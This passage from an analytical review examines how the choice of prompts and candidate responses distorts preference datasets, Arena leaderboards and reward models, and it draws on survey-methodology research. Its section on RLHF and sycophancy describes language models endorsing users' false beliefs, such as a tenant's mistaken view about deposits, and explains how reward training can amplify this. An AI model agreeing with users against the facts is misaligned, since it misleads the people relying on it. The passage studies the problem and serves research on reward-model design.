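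Removing models is another form of selection. Arena officially listed 47 models as retired, but Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing, including 80% of proprietary models and nearly 90% of open ones. Removal can affect the ranking because the prompts change over time. Russian prompts, for example, rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A model removed early isn't tested on the later prompts, so its score barely reflects how well it handles Russian, but its old results still affect the scores of the models it was compared with.

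Singh and colleagues illustrated this with a simulation of four models and two kinds of task. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first task but only 20% of the time on the second. When D was removed before most battles moved to the second task, the final order of the four models changed. The simulation shows that removals can reorder a ranking, but it gives little evidence of how often they do, because the researchers chose the win rates. Arena now publishes a list of the models it retires.

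### When versions of one model meet

Arena's choice of pairs can bias its scores if a single score per model fits the votes poorly. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) tested this fit in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, using 1.8 million Arena votes cast on 129 models between April 2023 and August 2024. For each pair, they compared the head-to-head result with the result implied by how both models did against shared opponents. For models from different companies, the two results agreed very closely on average.

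They didn't agree for related models. Llama 3 70B beat its smaller sibling, Llama 3 8B, in 64.7% of 7,797 decisive votes, although their results against other models implied 60.3%. To measure such differences, the researchers added a multiplier k to the Bradley–Terry formula:

ln(odds that A beats B) = k × (s_A − s_B)

Here s_A and s_B are the models' scores, and k is 1 for unrelated models. The best-fitting k was 1.37 for two versions of the same model, 1.26 for two sizes from the same generation, and 1.12 for other models from the same company. A k of 1.37 turns a predicted 55% into 57%, and 70% into 76%.

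A likely reason is that unrelated models differ in many ways, and voters' choices between them are partly a matter of taste. Two versions of one model give mostly similar answers, so voters judge them on the few details that differ, and more voters agree about which is better. Bakshi and colleagues found that k was higher when two models worded and formatted their answers alike. They caution that the votes don't distinguish this explanation from others, such as differences between voters.

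Since the formula doesn't fit related models, how often they battle each other could affect the scores. The effect was small because about 89% of the votes were between unrelated models. When the researchers corrected for relatedness, scores changed by 2.2 points on average and by at most 8. No model moved more than three places, and no two related models swapped order. The researchers also tried statistical models that allow cycles, but these predicted new votes almost no better. The cycles described in the previous section therefore seem to be weak or rare among Arena's models.

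The study's exact multipliers are less certain than its finding about the leaderboard. Only 17 pairs matched two versions of the same model, and their multiplier ranged from 1.19 to 1.64 depending on how the researchers treated ties and which votes they included. A smaller set of votes from 2025 showed an effect in the same direction, but less conclusively. In that set, a correction based on the similarity of the models' answers moved some scores by as much as 21 points. The direct test would be to rerun Arena with different pairings, which nobody has done.

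The choice of comparisons still matters to a developer who wants to know whether a new version beats the old one. In simulations based on the fitted model, about 260 direct votes between the two versions were enough to estimate the win rate to within 3 percentage points. Votes against other opponents left an error of 2.5 points no matter how many the researchers added.

### How few votes can change first place

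The top position on a leaderboard can depend on a handful of votes even when the leaderboard is accurate overall. In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) looked for the smallest changes that would replace the leading model. They estimated how much each vote affected the scores, changed the most influential votes, and refitted the scores. The table shows how many changes they needed in three sets of Arena votes, which covered text, questions about images, and building web pages.

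| Set of votes | Total votes | Votes dropped | Votes reversed | Votes added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 57,477 | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Images | 29,849 | 50 | 25 | No change within 5% of the total |
| Web pages | 10,501 | 179 | 12 | No change within 5% of the total |

The nine added votes are the most relevant to the choice of pairs. In one version of the test, the researchers chose only which models met, and the model with the higher score always won. Nine well-chosen pairings still changed the leader. Beating a model with a similar score raises the winner's score more than beating a much weaker one, so a few extra wins over models just below it can lift a runner-up past a leader it nearly equals. Real votes would include upsets, which makes the result harder to produce on purpose.

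The researchers found these worst cases by searching for them. When they changed up to 30 votes at random, the overall order barely moved. A stricter test, which required one model to overtake another by more than the uncertainty in both scores, took about 13 times as many changes on average across their datasets.

The same study removed whole models. On the text votes, deleting the most influential model, along with the 6.2% of votes that involved it, changed the ranks of 28 others, one of them by ten places. But only about 1.5% of all pairs of models swapped order, so most of the movement was among models with similar scores. Arena's own removals should change the ranking less, because Arena keeps using a retired model's old votes to score the others.

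### Why scores for single responses are less secure

For Arena, the plausible effects of selection are mostly 10 to 20 points, equivalent to winning 51% to 53% of votes. That can easily decide a close race for first place and the publicity that comes with it, but it can't make a weak model look like a leading one. A reward model is less protected against the same problems.

Arena has far more data about each model it ranks than a preference dataset usually has about each response. In the 1.8 million votes, each of the 129 models took part in almost 28,000 battles on average, against many different opponents, while a response in a preference dataset may appear in only one comparison. A model's Arena score also averages over thousands of prompts and voters, which smooths out many of the differences in taste that make the formula fail for a particular question.

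Developers also optimise much harder for reward scores. Publishing the best of 27 variants favours a variant whose score is too high by luck. Training a language model to get high scores from a reward model also favours responses whose scores are too high, but it searches through vastly more candidates, and usually nobody collects new votes on the highest-scoring responses before training ends.

The mix of comparisons also differs. Only about 11% of the Arena votes were between related models, whereas developers often ask annotators to compare two responses from the same model. If people judge such pairs more decisively, a reward model trained on a mixture of these and pairs of unrelated responses would misjudge some of the gaps between scores. Bakshi and colleagues present this only as a hypothesis. In one set of human judgements about summaries, they found a multiplier of 1.17 for pairs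 from the same model, but the effect wasn't clear in the part of the data meant for training.

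## Which wishes go unmeasured because no prompt or option raises them?

Uneven sampling distorts what a reward model learns about the contrasts people see. If a contrast never appears, no number of votes can show which side people prefer. For example, if both responses in every pair are equally formal, the votes can't show whether people want more or less formality.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. Suppose a reply's score depends on how warm it is and on whether it mentions faith:

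r = a × warmth + b × faith

Here faith is 1 for a reply that mentions it and 0 for one that doesn't, and b is how much people want it mentioned. People's choices then depend only on the gap between two replies' scores:

r_A − r_B = a × (warmth_A − warmth_B) + b × (faith_A − faith_B)

When both replies are secular, the last bracket is zero and b drops out. If every pair is like this, a population that wants religious replies makes the same choices as one that dislikes them. A million votes would give a very precise estimate of a but no information about b.

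Developers seldom exclude religious replies on purpose. They usually sample candidate responses independently from a model, so raters can compare a religious reply with a secular one only when the model happens to produce both. If a share q of its replies are religious, the share of pairs with one religious and one secular reply is 2q(1 − q). That is half of all pairs when q is 50%, about 8% when q is 4%, and 0.2% when q is 0.1%.

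### What people chose and what models wrote

Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, measured how often ordinary AI responses leave out values that people hold. They used two dimensions that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion, family ties and respect for authority, to secular-rational values, such as reason and openness to social change. The other runs from survival values, centred on economic and physical security, to self-expression values, centred on individual autonomy, tolerance and a say in public life.

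The researchers first tested four value dimensions from the literature with about 200 people in each of five countries. These participants could describe a better response if none of the options suited them, and they also wrote their own preferred responses to four prompts. The Inglehart–Welzel dimensions separated people's preferences most clearly, so the main survey focused on them.

For that survey, the polling company YouGov recruited a representative sample of 3,000 adults in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The researchers wrote 60 everyday prompts, including "Help me talk to my mom" and a request for a funny wedding toast. Each person saw 20 of them and chose among four short responses to each. One was the default response of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers picked the other three by hand from responses the same model wrote when asked for different perspectives.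 Two of these three stood at opposite ends of a value dimension, and the third was balanced. About 70% of the prompts used one of the two Inglehart–Welzel dimensions.

Choosing the secular-rational or self-expression response scored 1, the balanced response 0.5, and the traditional or survival response 0. Each person's score on a dimension was the average of their choices. Most people scored near the middle, but in every country a substantial share leaned towards each of the four combinations of values. Scores were similar across the five countries, which the researchers think may be because the prompts were everyday and non-political.

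They then gave the same prompts to 21 language models and let them answer freely. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, placed each answer on the same scale by comparing it with the balanced response. In English, nearly all the models' average scores fell on the secular-rational side of one dimension and the self-expression side of the other. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models moved towards traditional and survival values in Hindi.

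### How far the models' answers match people's choices

Zhang and colleagues report that the models' English answers align with only 41% of human preference scores. They took the lowest score of any model on each of the two dimensions and counted the people who scored at least that high on both. If the lowest model scores were 0.6 and 0.7, for instance, someone with 0.65 and 0.8 would count as a match, and someone with 0.5 and 0.9 would not. Because the figure compares average leanings, a person outside the 41% could still like the models' answers to many of the prompts.

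The researchers also excluded every choice of the default Llama response from the human scores, because the default usually leaned secular-rational or self-expression, which often gave that side two of the four options. Americans chose the default 61% of the time, Italians 53%, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%, compared with the 25% expected from random choice. Since the default is the survey option closest to what a model normally writes, the 41% figure probably understates how content people are with ordinary answers. When the researchers put the default choices back, people's scores shifted towards self-expression, but a significant part of each country's population still leaned towards survival values, and people remained evenly spread between traditional and secular-rational ones.

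Dropping so many choices also makes each person's score less reliable. On average, 14 of an American's 20 prompts would involve the two dimensions, and the American would choose something other than the default on five or six of them. If the prompts were split evenly between the dimensions, each score would rest on about three choices. If someone made those three choices at random from the three coded responses, their score would have a standard deviation of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of the spread between people is therefore chance, so the survey is better evidence that many people sometimes want a traditional or survival-minded response than of how many consistently want one.

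### Asking a model for different answers

Measuring how often the models write such responses is simpler, because it doesn't depend on how anyone scores people's choices. Zhang and colleagues sampled four responses to each prompt, the most that developers usually show an annotator. Averaged across models, only 15% of these sets contained a traditional response and 30% contained a survival one.

Sampling more responses in the same way would be an inefficient remedy. If every response had the same independent chance of being traditional, that chance would be about 4%, which gives four responses a 15% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.96⁴). A developer would then need 23 responses per prompt for a 60% chance of getting a traditional one. In practice it would take more, because some prompts are much less likely than others to produce one.

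Raising the temperature, which makes a model's word choice more random, didn't reliably widen the range of values either. GPT-4o's four ordinary replies to "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" all began with "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind.

The researchers got much more variety by asking a model to write all four responses at once and instructing it to make them "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because one kind of response in a set makes another of the same kind less likely. The instruction named neither of the two dimensions, yet the share of sets with a traditional response rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival response rose from 30% to 53%. On the procrastination prompt, GPT-4o now wrote one reply that treated the user's delay as a need for a break, one that offered to talk through the task, one that suggested chatting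 might just be more delay, and one that praised slowing down.

GPT-4o coded these responses too. On the hand-labelled survey responses, it agreed with the researchers 80–91% of the time, depending on the language and the dimension. Coding errors could easily explain small differences between models, but probably not a rise from 15% to 60%.

A more serious limit is that what counts as diverse depends on the model. If the model doesn't produce a value that some people hold, the set omits it, and this study would have detected the omission only if the value fell on one of the two dimensions the researchers had chosen. Zhang and colleagues accept that their evidence that ordinary sampling misses important values is stronger than their evidence that their method captures the rest. Even on the two dimensions they tested, 40% of the deliberately varied sets had no traditional response and 47% had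 no survival response.

### Training on responses that barely differ

Zhang and colleagues next tested whether this lack of variety affects what a model can learn. They used prompts from PRISM, which they regard as the most diverse open preference dataset before their own. Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released PRISM in 2024. Its 1,500 annotators talked with language models, often about values and controversial topics, and rated responses from 21 models.

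The researchers replaced PRISM's annotators with a GPT-4o judge that always favoured one value. When the target was traditional values, for example, the judge picked the most traditional of the four responses to each prompt. It did this for three sets of responses to the same prompts: PRISM's original set from 21 models and two sets written by Llama 3.3 70B, one by ordinary sampling and one by negatively correlated sampling. The researchers then trained two Llama models on the judge's choices and had the same judge compare each trained model with its original version. A win rate of 50% means training made no difference.

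The table shows the results for the smaller Llama model and one training method, direct preference optimisation, which fits the language model to the choices without a separate reward model.

| Value the judge favoured | One model, ordinary sampling | 21 models, original PRISM responses | One model, asked for diverse values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Survival | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |
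| Secular-rational | 52.8% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
| Self-expression | 67.6% | 63.2% | 95.8% |

Using 21 models instead of one helped little, because the models tend to express the same values. When four responses were equally secular, a judge looking for the traditional one had no basis for choosing, so the researchers picked a winner arbitrarily. As a result, much of the training data was noise, even though the judge's preferences never changed.

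The researchers tried three ways of retraining two models for each of four values. In all 24 combinations, the deliberately varied responses gave the highest win rate. A fourth method, which only showed the model ten example choices in its prompt, was less reliable. For survival values, the smaller model's win rate was 42.8% with examples from the varied set and 49.4% with PRISM's original responses.

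Zhang and colleagues conclude that standard methods cannot learn these preferences from PRISM's original responses. That is slightly too strong, since retraining on those responses for survival values produced win rates of 60–65%. But this experiment isolates the effect of the options better than any other evidence in this section, because the prompts, judge and training methods stayed the same. It doesn't show how large the effect would be with human annotators, who would also choose responses for their accuracy, length or tone.

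### A dataset designed to contain contrasts

Zhang and colleagues used negatively correlated sampling to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are not in English. In the first turn of each conversation, annotators chose among three deliberately varied responses and one default. In later turns, all four responses were varied. Annotators were instructed to follow their own opinions and ignore what the company might value.

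Annotators wrote many of the prompts and also judged prompts that the researchers had prepared. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so other researchers can see how people disagree about the same responses. Most earlier datasets have only one annotator per prompt, which makes it hard to tell whether judgments differ because of the people or the prompts.

The prepared prompts left out some of the subjects on which people disagree most. The researchers had Llama write these prompts and instructed it to avoid politics, physical and mental health, and human and civil rights, among other topics. Annotators could bring up politics or religion in their own prompts, but only one person judged the responses to each of those. The dataset is therefore weakest at showing how a population disagrees about answers to political prompts.

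The researchers also had trouble recruiting a representative group. Every annotator needed some English, and many people over 55 needed help by video call to use the software. A subset of 2,215 annotators roughly matches each country's mix of ages, genders and ethnicities, but the researchers couldn't match education levels, and they warn against treating the subset as fully representative.

### Checking what a dataset can measure

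A developer can check which differences are missing from the response pairs before paying anyone to judge them. Movva and colleagues distinguish a dataset's measurable preferences, which are the ways its paired responses differ, from its expressed preferences, which are the differences that predict people's choices. If every pair contains two secular responses, a preference for religious ones isn't measurable. If the pairs each contain one religious and one secular response but annotators choose both kinds equally often, the preference is measurable but not expressed.

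Their method has three steps:

1. They convert each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, subtract one response's list from the other's, and train a small network called a sparse autoencoder to describe the differences. It has 32 features to work with and uses about four of them for each pair.
2. A language model looks at five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes the feature in words, such as "uses emojis". Another model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers discard any description that doesn't match the feature reliably.
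3. They estimate how much each remaining feature changes a response's chance of winning when the two responses are equally long.

Only the third step uses people's choices. The features leave out a good deal of what drives those choices. On average, they improved on chance by 67% as much as a trained reward model did when predicting which response people preferred. But they seem to capture some of people's reasons. In Community Alignment, 60% of annotators' written explanations matched at least one feature active in the pair of responses being explained, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

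Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. In two of them, Community Alignment and PRISM, annotators were told to start conversations about their values. PRISM's responses differed mainly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with a topic such as abortion at all. Community Alignment's differed more in substance, such as whether they recommended practical steps or a change of mindset. PRISM's annotators could therefore express a view about evasiveness, while Community Alignment's could express one about the advice itself. The researchers attribute the difference to how each dataset's responses were sampled, which seems likely, although the annotators and the models also differed. Milli worked on both this study and Community Alignment, so the study isn't fully independent support for that dataset's design.

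When the responses being compared differ in some feature, repeated judgements by the same people can reveal what a minority wants. In the Community Alignment dataset, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered a response's chance of winning by 48 percentage points on average. Movva and colleagues followed individual annotators across many comparisons and estimated that 18% of them preferred paragraphs. If every response had used bullet points, the dataset could not have shown either preference.

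### Opposite verdicts on refusal

The same study found that people appear to want opposite things in different datasets. In HH-RLHF, responses that went along with a violent or illegal request won 14 percentage points less often than responses that refused. In Arena, refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 points. The researchers read the Arena pairs in which refusal was strongest and found that the losing model had correctly refused a toxic request, while the winner had often produced unsafe content.

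The two groups may disagree less than this suggests. Anthropic's annotators were provoking the model on purpose, while an Arena visitor who asks for something illicit will probably vote for the model that provides it. The datasets also differ in their prompts, people and models, and the effects are correlations, so the contrast doesn't show how much the choice of candidate responses matters on its own.

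Movva and colleagues also used one language model to check five of the datasets for the same twelve features, which at least kept the definitions constant. Flippant jokes made a response more likely to be preferred on Reddit and Arena but less likely in HH-RLHF. Reddit users favoured responses that took a critical stance, while Community Alignment's annotators disfavoured them. Developers often combine several datasets in training, and such conflicts then become part of the hidden context that a reward model averages over.

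Developers may also reject a preference they have measured. The researchers took the 1,000 Arena comparisons in which the refusal feature was strongest and reversed the winner in each. A reward model trained on the altered data scored 46.2% on a safety test, up from 8.9%, where guessing would score 25%. Its results on other tests held steady. Reversing votes makes sense if a developer is using them to apply its own standards, but the altered data are no longer evidence of what Arena's visitors wanted.

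### The mix of prompts

Even when every contrast appears in the data, the mix of prompts can reverse the overall result. Suppose annotators compare a candid response with a gentler one. On factual prompts, 70% prefer the candid response, but on prompts about grief only 30% do. If 90% of the prompts are factual, candour wins

0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 30% = 66%

of comparisons. If only 40% are factual, it wins

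0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 30% = 46%

The developer would report that the public prefers candour in the first case and gentleness in the second, even though everyone's preferences are the same in both. The majority changes when fewer than half of the prompts are factual.

A reward model takes both the prompt and the response as input, so with enough examples of each kind it could learn to score candid answers higher on factual questions and gentle ones higher when the user is grieving. It can't learn this difference if the data contain no prompts about grief. It might then apply the pattern from factual questions and score candid answers higher for bereaved users too, and no comparison in the data would correct this.

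Something similar may have happened with sustainability in Community Alignment. Movva and colleagues found that emphasising it lowered a response's chance of winning by 34 percentage points. General hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, because most annotators who gave a political position placed themselves in the centre or on the left. In the examples the researchers read, sustainability mostly had nothing to do with what the user had asked. The request for diverse values may have encouraged the model to bring it up where nobody wanted it. A reward model trained on these comparisons could wrongly penalise an emphasis on sustainability when a user asks how to reduce their household's emissions. Including a contrast is therefore not enough if it appears only on prompts where it is irrelevant.

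The right mix depends on the target distribution. Several are reasonable, and the annotators' choices don't settle which is right. A developer could copy users' current mix of conversations, but heavy users would then count for more than everyone else, and people who once got a poor answer about grief may have stopped asking. OpenAI's limit of 200 prompts per customer for InstructGPT reduced the first problem but not the second. A developer could also give more weight to conversations with higher stakes. In the 90/10 mix, counting each conversation about grief nine times would reduce candour's share to exactly 50%, and any greater weight would put gentleness ahead.

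### Only some pairs can reveal a preference for agreement

The same reasoning applies to sycophancy, a language model's tendency to endorse a user's beliefs even when they are false. Suppose the tenant writes, "I know landlords never have to return a deposit." Some candidate responses agree and others correct the mistake. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, point out that only pairs with one response of each kind can change the reward for agreeing relative to correcting. If both responses agree, annotators can choose the clearer or friendlier one, but they can't say whether they would have preferred a correction.

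To measure what annotators prefer in mixed pairs, Shapira and colleagues take the share P who choose the agreeing response in each pair and average its log-odds:

bias = average of ln(P / (1 − P)) over mixed pairs

They prove that if the Bradley–Terry formula fits people's choices, agreeing responses get a higher average score than corrections exactly when this bias is positive. Agreement can win most of the pairs and still get the lower average score. Suppose one agreeing response is compared with ten corrections. It wins 55% of votes against nine of them, which contributes 0.20 each time, but only 10% against the tenth, which contributes −2.20. The average is about −0.04, so the corrections score slightly higher on average. If the formula doesn't fit, agreement still gets a higher average score when the bias is positive and large enough to outweigh the reward model's errors on mixed pairs.

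These results assume unlimited data and a reward model that can give each response any score. A real network might learn something about agreement from unmixed pairs. If annotators choose the more flattering of two agreeing responses, the network could learn to reward flattery and then favour agreement in general. But its ranking of mixed pairs would still be a guess, as it would be for any other kind of pair missing from the data.

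Shapira and colleagues also tested existing public reward models. For each prompt containing a user's mistaken belief, they generated 64 agreeing responses and 64 corrections. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of prompts. The researchers also sampled several responses from a language model and kept the one with the highest score. Sampling more responses made the one they kept more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others. This confirms that the scores predict whether sycophancy will rise or fall. The researchers didn't vary the reward models' training data, so the experiment doesn't test how many mixed pairs a dataset needs.

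Adding contrasts to a dataset can therefore also teach a model preferences its developer doesn't want it to learn. A developer who has annotators compare a response that agrees with the user and one that corrects them will find out which they favour, but if they favour agreement, the reward model will learn to score it higher. Shapira and colleagues suspect, but haven't tested, that this bias is strongest when the person who writes a prompt also judges the responses, as in HH-RLHF, PRISM and Arena, because people who hold a misconception may prefer the answer that confirms it. If they are right, letting annotators write their own prompts would bring more of people's concerns into the data but also make the reward model more sycophantic.

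## How much do survey answers depend on the questions and options offered?

Comparisons between existing preference datasets rarely isolate the effect of the questions. Survey researchers can isolate it with a split-ballot experiment, in which they divide a sample at random, ask each half a different version of a question and compare the answers. Because the two halves are similar, a large difference must come from the question.

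These experiments show that a short list of options can change which answer is most popular, and that many people will answer a question they have no opinion on. But some answers hardly change between versions of a question, and wording can affect a person's answer even when the question is about a definite fact.

### What a list of answers adds and leaves out

Howard Schuman and Jacqueline Scott (1987), in *Problems in the Use of Survey Questions to Measure Public Opinion*, asked one group of Americans to name the most important problem facing the country. They gave a second group a list of four problems that people rarely name unprompted: the energy shortage, the quality of public schools, legalised abortion and pollution. The second group could also name a different problem. One of the four listed problems was the answer of 2.4% of the first group and 60% of the second. The share choosing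 public schools was 1.2% in the first group and 32% in the second.

Most people chose from the list even though the question explicitly allowed other answers. Annotators who compare two candidate responses usually aren't told they can suggest something else.

Open questions are also biased, towards whatever comes to mind first. Schuman and Scott also asked about the most important events or changes of the past half-century. Fewer than 2% of people named the invention of the computer when they had to think of an answer themselves, but about 30% chose it from a list. Some may not have thought of an invention as an event. So many people may care about an issue even if few raise it unprompted.

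Schuman and Stanley Presser had earlier compared open and closed versions of a question about what people most prefer in a job, and Kalton and Schuman (1982) review the results in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*. The closed version offered high income, job security, short hours, chances for advancement, and important work that gives a feeling of accomplishment. Of those who saw this list, 59.1% chose accomplishment and 17.2% chose advancement. In the open version, only 21.3% and 1.8% gave comparable answers. Nearly 60% of the open answers were not on the list, such as pleasant work or good working conditions.

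Schuman and Presser tried to fix this in two further experiments by building the list from people's own answers, but the new list still covered only 58% of the open answers. The format also affected comparisons between groups. In the first experiment, men were more likely than women to choose pay and advancement from the list, but the open answers showed no such difference.

Schuman and Presser found indirect evidence that a well-made list sometimes classifies people more accurately than an open question does, perhaps because everyone considers the same options. Geer (1991), in *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?*, tested the main claim made for open questions, that they capture what matters to people, and found that on balance they do. An open question is therefore better for finding out which options belong on the list, and a closed one for seeing how people choose among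 them.

### Answers from people who have no opinion

Schuman and Presser also asked people about two proposed laws so obscure that few could have heard of them. About 30% gave an opinion anyway. When the question offered "no opinion" as an answer, the figure fell to 10% or less. George Bishop and colleagues got similar results with an issue they had made up.

A stronger filter is to first ask people, "Do you have an opinion on this?" In most experiments, this raised the share who reported no opinion by 20 to 25 percentage points. The increase was much smaller for a very familiar topic and much larger for an unfamiliar one.

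How much harm these empty answers do depends on how people produce them. Suppose 70% of annotators have a real preference between two responses, and 60% of those prefer A. If the other 30% pick at random, A's recorded share is

0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 50% = 57%

Random answers pull the result towards an even split, but with enough annotators A still wins. If the 30% all choose B because it is longer, A's share is

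0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 0% = 42%

and the data record a majority for B. More annotators of the same kind would only make this result look more certain.

In most of Schuman and Presser's experiments, the filter did not change the balance of opinion among people who still gave an opinion. The extra answers collected without the filter therefore often did not distort the results, but the researchers could know this only because they had asked the questions both with and without it.

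Offering a "no opinion" option can also lose real opinions. Krosnick and colleagues (2002), in *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality*, analysed nine experiments from three household surveys. The least educated people were the most likely to choose the option, and people chose it more often when they answered in secret or late in the interview. Offering it did not make the remaining answers more stable over time, as it should have if it removed only answers from people with no real opinion. Krosnick and colleagues concluded that some people use the option to avoid the work of reporting an opinion they do have.

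Offering a middle option can also change survey results. Kalton, Roberts and Holt (1980), in *The Effects of Offering a Middle Response Option with Opinion Questions*, ran six split-ballot tests in which a random half of the sample could choose a neutral answer. Offering this option raised the share of neutral answers by 15 to 49 percentage points. Presser and Schuman found increases of 10 to 20 points in their own tests, where the new neutral answers came proportionately from both sides, so the balance between supporters and opponents stayed the same. This pattern did not hold in two of the three comparable tests by Kalton and colleagues, so a researcher can't assume that leaving out the middle option preserves the balance.

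Neutral answers also don't all mean the same thing. Sturgis, Roberts and Smith (2014), in *Middle alternatives revisited*, asked people who had chosen "neither agree nor disagree" what they meant by it. Most had no opinion and had apparently preferred not to admit it. "Tie" votes on Chatbot Arena could be similarly mixed, since a visitor might choose that option after finding two answers equally good or without reading either.

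Some people also tend to agree with whatever statement they hear. In another of Schuman and Presser's experiments, 59.6% agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime. When a second group was told instead that social conditions are more to blame, only 43.2% disagreed. The wording changed whether a majority appeared to blame individuals.

### A dilemma without the option of equal treatment

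The Moral Machine, a website about self-driving cars, shows how much survey answers can depend on one missing option. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports almost 40 million decisions from visitors in 233 countries and territories. Each visitor saw a car that could not avoid killing someone and chose which of two groups it should spare. The groups could differ in size, age, sex, fitness and social status, in whether they were crossing legally, and in whether they were people or pets. The researchers varied these features at random to estimate how much each one affected the choice.

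Visitors most strongly favoured people over pets, larger groups over smaller ones, and the young over the old. They spared the young in about three out of four dilemmas that set young against old, a gap of 49 percentage points. This preference was weaker in a group of countries that included China and Japan. The visitors had chosen to come to the site and were disproportionately young men, so the results don't represent any country's population.

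Visitors to the Moral Machine could not choose a car that ignored age, sex or status. In *Life and Death Decisions of Autonomous Vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) added this option in several studies, and people overwhelmingly chose it. Bigman and Gray concluded that the apparent wish for unequal treatment came from the way the Moral Machine posed its dilemmas. The option was also realistic, since an ethics commission appointed by the German government had recommended in 2017 that cars make no distinction by personal features such as age or sex.

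The Moral Machine's results are still informative, because visitors who were indifferent to age would have spared the young and the old about equally often. The two studies may both be right about the same people, since a person can want cars to ignore age and still spare the child when forced to choose. The Moral Machine measured which group people favour if the car must discriminate, while the second study measured whether they want it to discriminate at all.

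Adding an option to treat everyone equally could also influence people's answers. Equal treatment is attractive as a general principle, and agreeing with it is easier than deciding who dies. Some people who choose it might feel differently about a particular crash. But a government that relied only on the Moral Machine to learn how to rank lives would not find out that most people, when asked, prefer that it not rank them.

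### Who decides which issues belong in the survey?

Adding options to each question doesn't settle which questions a survey should contain. In *Public Opinion Does Not Exist* (1973), the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu argued that opinion polls assume that everyone can form an opinion and that all opinions carry equal weight. Putting the same question to everyone, he argued, also assumes that people agree on which questions deserve asking. He thought they don't, and that pollsters ask about whatever concerns the politicians and institutions that pay them. He reported that French pollsters asked fewer than twenty questions about education between 1960 and 1968, but more than two hundred after the protests of May 1968 made it a political problem.

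His title overstates the case, since a poll about schools can still measure what people think about schools. But the percentages don't show whether people wanted a decision on any of the questions asked, or would have put rent or wages first. Similarly, a developer that asks annotators to compare thousands of responses for tone learns which tone they prefer, but not whether they consider tone important or would have put something else first.

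The choice of issues matters even more when researchers combine the answers into one score. The political scientist David Broockman (2016) argued in *Approaches to Studying Policy Representation* that a voter's ideological score mostly measures how consistently the voter sides with the left or the right across issues, and only weakly indicates how moderate the voter is on any one issue.

Suppose a voter wants the most left-wing policy on health care and the most right-wing policy on crime. A survey scores each left-wing answer 1 and each right-wing answer 0. With five questions on each subject, the voter's average is 0.5, which looks moderate even though the voter holds no moderate views. With eight questions on health care and two on crime, the same voter scores 0.8 and looks firmly left-wing, although only the mix of questions has changed.

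The same caution applies to the survey by Zhang and colleagues described in the previous section. It scored a balanced response 0.5, so some people in the middle of the scale may have wanted balanced responses to every prompt, while others may have wanted traditional responses to half the prompts and secular-rational ones to the rest. A developer who gave them all balanced responses would satisfy only the first group.

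The order of questions can also affect the answers. In an experiment that Kalton and Schuman describe, 34% of people said that driving standards had fallen when this question came first, compared with 27% when it followed a question about young drivers. Some people may have assumed that the general question, when it came second, was about all other drivers. The order did not affect answers to the question about young drivers, and it affected answers to the general question only among people aged 45 or over.

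### Is there a settled preference to find?

Some psychologists think that people often lack settled preferences and instead construct them when asked, from whatever considerations the question brings to mind. Experiments have found, for example, that people choose differently when told that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when told that it has a 10% death rate.

Answers that vary with the question don't by themselves prove that people lack a definite preference, because answers about plain facts can vary just as much. Kalton and Schuman describe a telephone survey that asked about family income in steps. One version started at $5,000 and asked whether the family earned more than that, then moved up until the person said no. Another started at $25,000 and moved down until the person said yes. Every family had an income, but 37.5% reported at least $15,000 in the first version and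 63.7% did in the second. A researcher can check tax records to see which version is closer, but no such record exists for preferences.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, apply this question to AI training data. They want developers to check whether an annotator's answer reflects a preference at all before deciding how to combine it with other people's. A "non-attitude", at one extreme, is an answer from someone who has no view but wants to complete the task. A constructed preference comes next. It reflects something the person cares about but might change with the wording. A settled preference should stay the same when the question is repeated or reworded.

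For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped these prompts by theme, such as privacy or harm to children, and called annotators inconsistent if their ratings varied widely within themes, compared with a random baseline for the same person. Removing the inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

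But this measure doesn't test whether people contradict themselves. Li and colleagues designed the prompts to run from benign to clearly harmful, so a sensible person's ratings should vary. If each of five prompts on a theme is more harmful than the last, someone who rates them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 has the same variance as someone who gives those ratings in a random order. With the same baseline, a person who rates all five at 90 would look more consistent than either, despite missing every difference between the prompts. The measure also varied much more from theme to theme than from person to person, as we would expect if it mainly reflected how varied each theme's prompts were.

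The 18.6% figure is also hard to reproduce from the paper's counts. Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five annotators and took the majority's verdict, with 50 as the line between harmless and harmful. Removing the less consistent half of the annotators from the pool changed the verdict for 17 of 150 prompts, or 11.3%, and removing the more consistent half changed it for 11. Together the two counts come to 18.7%, so the 18.6% figure may combine them.

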